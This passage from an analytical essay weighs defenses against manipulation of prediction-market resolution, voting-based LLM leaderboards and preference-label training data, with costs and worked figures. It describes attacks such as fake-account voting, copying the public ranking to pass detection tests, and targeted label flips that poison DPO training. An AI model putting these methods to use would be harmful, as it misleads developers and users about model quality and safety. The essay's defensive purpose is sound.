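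Control can also be concentrated before any vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) examined one group of Polymarket bets and found that a single address made 66% of the 13,707 proposals in September 2025. In November, the largest proposer made 45% of 27,378 proposals, and there were only 64 disputes. More than 99.7% of first proposals in those months matched the final result. This is weak evidence that they were accurate, because an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the final result.

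The SoK survey favors secret ballots, randomly chosen panels, and larger panels with higher bonds on appeal, so that an attacker must pay more each time someone disputes the result. It also warns that a successful attack may lower the token's price, so the next attacker could buy the same share of the votes for less.

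## What raises the cost, and who else pays for it?

A defense can raise the price of an account, the number of accounts an attacker needs, the price of each action, the number of false votes or labels needed, or the chance of detection. Honest participants usually bear part of the expense, in money, time, privacy or influence over the result:

| Defense | What it raises | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
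| Login | Price of an account | Visitors who want to stay anonymous |
| Limit on votes per account | Number of accounts | The most active voters |
| Challenge before each vote | Price of an action | Everyone who votes |
| Test of voting behavior | Chance of detection | Voters with unusual tastes |
| Noisy public ranking | Chance of detection | Readers of the ranking |
| Reweighted votes | Number of models an attacker must add | Developers of low-ranked models |
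| Robust training | Number of label flips | Users of the trained model |
| Audits and repeat labels | Chance of detection, number of flips | The developer |

### Logins, limits and challenges

A site can require an email address, a social media profile or a phone number before anyone votes. Most honest visitors already have one, as *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out, while an attacker may need thousands. The paper also warns that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

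Requiring a login may drive away some honest voters, which reduces the number of false votes an attacker needs. If a quarter of honest voters leave, that number falls by about a quarter.

Limits on each account have the same side effect. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the activity of honest users, for example by setting it at their median number of votes. Suppose ten people cast 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 votes. A limit at the median of two affects only four of them but removes 18 of the 35 votes. An attacker should then need about 2.4 times as many accounts as under a limit of ten, because each account can cast only a fifth as many votes but there are about half as many honest votes to outweigh. Chatbot Arena has also limited the daily votes from each internet address, which can restrict people who share a connection at an office or university.

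Attackers can pay services to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, so each puzzle adds to the price of an attack. If a service charges a fifth of a cent per puzzle, the 206,000 interactions that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first would cost another $412. If a puzzle takes an honest visitor ten seconds, solving one for each of the 1.67 million votes in the same records would take about 4,640 hours. At $10 an hour, that time would be worth over 100 times what the attacker pays the service. A site can reduce this burden by challenging only suspicious visitors, but it then needs a way to identify them.

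Leaderboards can also restrict which models enter. A developer that wants a score before a model's public release must give Arena at least 30 days of access to the model and publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score. Such rules make it harder to add models just to shift the ranking of others, but they are also harder for a small research group to meet than for a large company.

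### Testing a voter's behavior

Honest voters tend to prefer highly ranked models, so an account that often votes against the ranking looks suspicious. Huang, Nasr and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. For each of an account's votes, the operator estimates the probability that an honest user would have cast it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood *L* of the whole sequence, and the test score is

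*T* = −2 ln *L*

A high score means an improbable sequence. The operator simulates many honest voters and flags an account if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters score as high.

Suppose the higher-ranked model has a 70% chance of winning each battle. An attacker who votes at random in battles without the target model will vote against the ranking about half the time, compared with 30% for honest voters. The test catches this attacker 25% of the time after 20 such votes and 96% of the time after 100. Tight limits on votes per account therefore weaken the test. With four votes per account, it would flag only people who voted against the ranking every time, which a random voter has a 1 in 16 chance of doing.

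With a 1% threshold, the test will flag some honest voters. If all 477,322 users in Chatbot Arena's records had voted often enough for a meaningful test, it would flag about 4,770 of them. The real number could be higher, because the test compares each person with the average user. Someone who consistently prefers short, plain answers may keep voting against the ranking without any bad intent. Discarding those votes would also move the ranking towards majority taste.

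An attacker can pass the test by voting as the public ranking predicts in every battle that doesn't include the target. The target appears in only a small share of battles, so nearly all of the account's votes look normal. In the experiments, the test detected attackers who voted at random but not those who used the ranking.

### A ranking with deliberate errors

The operator can respond by adding random noise to the published scores while keeping the true ones secret. Anyone who copies the published ranking now copies its errors too. The operator compares two explanations for an account's votes:

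Λ = P(votes given the published scores) / P(votes given the true scores)

A large Λ suggests that the voter is following the published scores. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but the published scores give A a 70% chance of beating B. Each vote for A multiplies Λ by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each vote for B multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. After 50 such battles, Λ is about 61 for a copier who votes for A 35 times and about 0.013 for an honest voter who splits 25 to 25.

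Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that more noise made copiers easier to detect but moved models further from their true ranks. On a close leaderboard, noise large enough to reorder the top models can still leave copiers hard to detect. In November 2026, the top model on Arena's text leaderboard led by seven points. Random errors with a standard deviation of ten points on each score would reverse the published order of the top two models about 31% of the time, but would barely change the predicted chance of either one winning a battle. By a rough calculation, the operator would need about 9,500 votes from an account to catch a copier 95% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate, even if every battle was evenly matched.

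Catching the same copier within 100 votes would require errors with a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, but only 34 points separated first place from 15th. Slight noise can therefore expose an account that votes thousands of times, but it does little against an attack that spreads its votes across many accounts.

If an operator releases its voting records, anyone can recalculate the true scores. Deliberate errors in the published scores therefore work only if the operator also withholds or alters the records. Hiding the data from attackers would also prevent outside researchers from checking the ranking.

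### Changing how votes count

A leaderboard can also reduce the effect of false input by changing its ranking formula. Adding models can lift another model's rank because the Bradley-Terry formula resembles the Borda count, which gives a full point for every place on a ballot.

Fleisig and colleagues adapt a variant from the Pacific island nation of Nauru, where a voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Moving from ninth to tenth place on a ballot lowers a candidate's score by only about a hundredth of a point, instead of a full point.

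Suppose most of 100 voters prefer B to A, and A's supporters add copies of a third candidate. B's supporters rank all the copies last, while A's supporters rank them between A and B. These are the smallest numbers of copies that put A ahead:

| Voters who prefer B to A | Copies needed, Borda count | Copies needed, Nauru's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 3 |
| 65 | 1 | 13 |
| 70 | 2 | impossible |

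Arena's voters compare two answers and never fill in a full ballot, so Fleisig and colleagues use an approximation. They rank the models by their head-to-head results and give wins by the model in place *r* the weight

(1 − β) + β/*r*

before fitting the Bradley-Terry formula. With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 a model's wins count in inverse proportion to its rank. They tested this "harmonic" weighting on their dataset of 55 models by adding up to ten copies of whichever model helped the target most. The last column, calculated from the rank correlations they report, shows how many of the 1,485 pairs of models change order even without an attack:

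| β | Largest gain in places | Average gain in places | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 110 |

They favor β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. But the average model can gain slightly more, 2.81 places instead of 2.74. The reweighting therefore limits the largest jumps without making the attack less useful to a typical developer. It would help an operator worried that a mediocre model might suddenly enter the top five, but would do almost nothing for one worried that every developer might try to gain two or three places.

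On these figures, β = 0.5 looks like the better compromise because it lowers both the largest and the average gain and reverses half as many pairs. But the differences in the average are small and come from a single dataset. Fleisig and colleagues leave the effect on false votes and skewed prompts for future work.

This defense disadvantages developers of weak models. With β = 0.75, a win by the last-placed model counts about a quarter as much as a win by the leader, so people who prefer that model have less influence.

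Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering skewed prompts by sorting them into groups, such as by language, and weighting the groups equally. An attacker could then no longer raise a model's rank by flooding the site with prompts in the model's best language. But if 50,000 votes are on English prompts and 100 on Hungarian ones, equal weights make each Hungarian vote count 500 times as much as an English one. Anyone able to cast false votes on Hungarian prompts could then change the rankings more easily.

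### Training with fewer labels

In training, the developer can limit the effect of label flips by leaving out the comparisons where a flip would do the most damage, as Yang and colleagues do for DPO. The developer chooses *K*, the largest number of flips it wants to guard against, and removes the *K* comparisons whose answers differ most in their features. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. In both versions, the developer doesn't try to identify which labels are false.

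With *N* comparisons, the gradient during training then differs from the gradient on the full clean dataset by at most

*B* + *K*δ / (*N* − *K*)

*B* is the error the defense causes by leaving out honest labels, and δ is the largest change in the total gradient that flipping any one remaining label could cause. Dividing the result by the smallest curvature gives an upper limit on how far the trained model can move.

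For example, suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, *K* = 100, δ = 1.2, and flipping one of the removed comparisons would have changed the gradient by 1.5 on average. Surviving flips then contribute 0.012 to the bound, and the paper's formula for the largest possible *B* adds 0.027, for a total of 0.039. The same reasoning limits the effect of 100 flips on ordinary DPO to 0.015. A developer who relies on these limits therefore gets a weaker guarantee with the defense than without it. The defended model has the stronger guarantee only if leaving out the honest labels does little harm, which here means *B* is below about 0.003.

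Yang and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't rank methods. They compared them in experiments on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, flipping 30% of the labels as a severe stress test. Some versions also added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which increases the curvature. The table shows the KL divergence from a model that ordinary DPO produced from clean labels, so lower is better. In the "no attack" column, the developer still prepares for 48,000 flips:

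| Method | No attack | Random flips | Largest differences flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trimming cancels an attack that flips exactly the comparisons it removes, because the remaining data are the same as they would be without the attack. It failed against the targeted attack, which was designed to produce a particular model. Trimming removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, so false labels still made up about a quarter of the remaining data, and the model ended up further from the clean one than with no defense. Adding the penalty fixed this, though the penalty alone achieved most of the improvement.

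Planning for the wrong kind of error can be worse than not planning for errors at all. A method designed for random mistakes had the best result against random flips, 0.010, but scored 1.079 under the targeted attack, nearly four times the figure for ordinary DPO.

The "no attack" column shows the harm from using a defense when all the labels are honest. Trimming with the penalty raises the divergence by 0.080 when nobody attacks and lowers it by 0.171 under the targeted attack. If harm is proportional to the divergence, the defense is worth using only when the chance of such an attack is above about 32%. The developer also pays for the labels it discards. At the earlier illustrative price of $3.75 each, removing 48,000 labels wastes $180,000.

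When the attack was small, the defense did more damage than the attack. In a second experiment on three datasets of 6,000 comparisons each, a targeted attack flipped 5% of the labels. Ordinary DPO ended up with a divergence of 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean model, compared with 0.024 to 0.039 for trimming with the penalty. When the attack flipped 30% of the labels, the defense helped on all three datasets. On the Reddit data, for instance, it cut the divergence from 0.110 to 0.039.

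Choosing *K* is also difficult. The guarantee fails if *K* is too low, and a high *K* discards more honest labels. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the best *K* for trimming alone was zero in eight of nine runs. They could find the best *K* only by comparing with a model trained on clean labels, which a real developer would lack. The choice of *K* mattered less when they combined trimming with the penalty, and the combination beat ordinary DPO at every *K* they tried.

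These tests used linear models with fixed features. A small neural network gave a similar pattern, but nobody has yet shown that the defense works when a full language model learns its own features.

### Who corrects a false label?

No trader profits from correcting a false preference label, so the developer has to pay for the correction, either by collecting several labels for each comparison or by having an expert check some of the labels.

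Repeat labeling works if the attacker can corrupt only a few of the labels on each comparison. Suppose the attacker controls *C* of the *m* labels, and a share *p* of honest raters prefer the better answer. For the better answer to win on average, the developer needs

*m* > 2*pC* / (2*p* − 1)

If the attacker controls two of the labels on a comparison, the developer needs five in total when honest raters always agree, seven when 75% of them agree, 13 when 60% do and 23 when 55% do. At $3.75 per label, collecting one label for each of 160,800 comparisons costs $603,000, and collecting seven for each costs about $4.2 million.

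Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove a related result for online RLHF. Once the attacker can falsify many comparisons of each behavior, the number of comparisons their method collects grows in proportion to the number falsified. The method needs an upper limit on falsified comparisons in advance, and they note that no defense works if the attacker can change every comparison.

Audits are much cheaper if the developer only wants to know whether there is a problem. Suppose 1% of labels are false and an expert checks *n* random labels without ever making a mistake. The chance of missing every false label is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when

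*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

Auditing 299 comparisons is enough to notice the corruption with 95% probability, and for a large dataset this number doesn't depend on the dataset's size. At $3.75 each, the audits cost about $1,120. Even if a lawyer charging $400 an hour spends five minutes on each comparison, the audits cost about $10,000.

Detecting corruption takes much less work than removing it. If 1% of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons are false, auditing 299 labels will find about three of the 1,608 false ones. The developer still has to find the rest or discard the work of the raters responsible.

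The calculation also depends on the false labels being common. In the earlier example, a rater flipped five of the 100 labels about drug interactions. Those five are only 0.003% of the full dataset, so a random audit would have to cover about 72,500 labels, or 45% of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The audit would cost about $272,000, while the rater earned $18.75 for the five labels.

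If the developer suspects that subject, auditing 45 of its 100 labels is enough. But auditing 45 labels in each of the 1,608 subjects would take 72,360 audits, which brings back the original workload. Concentrating on subjects where errors could cause serious harm, such as medicine, takes fewer audits but leaves the other subjects exposed.

Honest disagreement makes flipped labels even harder to detect. Suppose the expert disagrees with 25% of honest labels because tastes differ. Flipping 1% of labels raises the disagreement rate only to 25.5%. Among 299 audited labels, the expert would disagree with about 74 honest labels and two flipped ones that look just like them. Detecting the half-point increase reliably, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes about 82,000 audits and requires the developer to already know the normal rate exactly.

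Detecting flipped labels becomes impractical on closely divided questions. In the earlier case of a 60–40 split, careful raters and experts disagree 48% of the time, and flipping 1% of the labels raises this to only 48.04%. Detecting that increase would require auditing about 17 million labels, far more than the dataset contains.

A developer could recreate the trader's profit motive by paying a bounty for each false label found. If 1% of labels are false and checking one costs $3.75, the bounty must be at least $375 to make random searching worthwhile. If only 0.1% are false, the bounty must be at least $3,750. Someone also has to decide which claims are valid. Traders who correct a price find out whether they were right when the market settles, but no later event shows who was right in a disagreement about tone or politeness.
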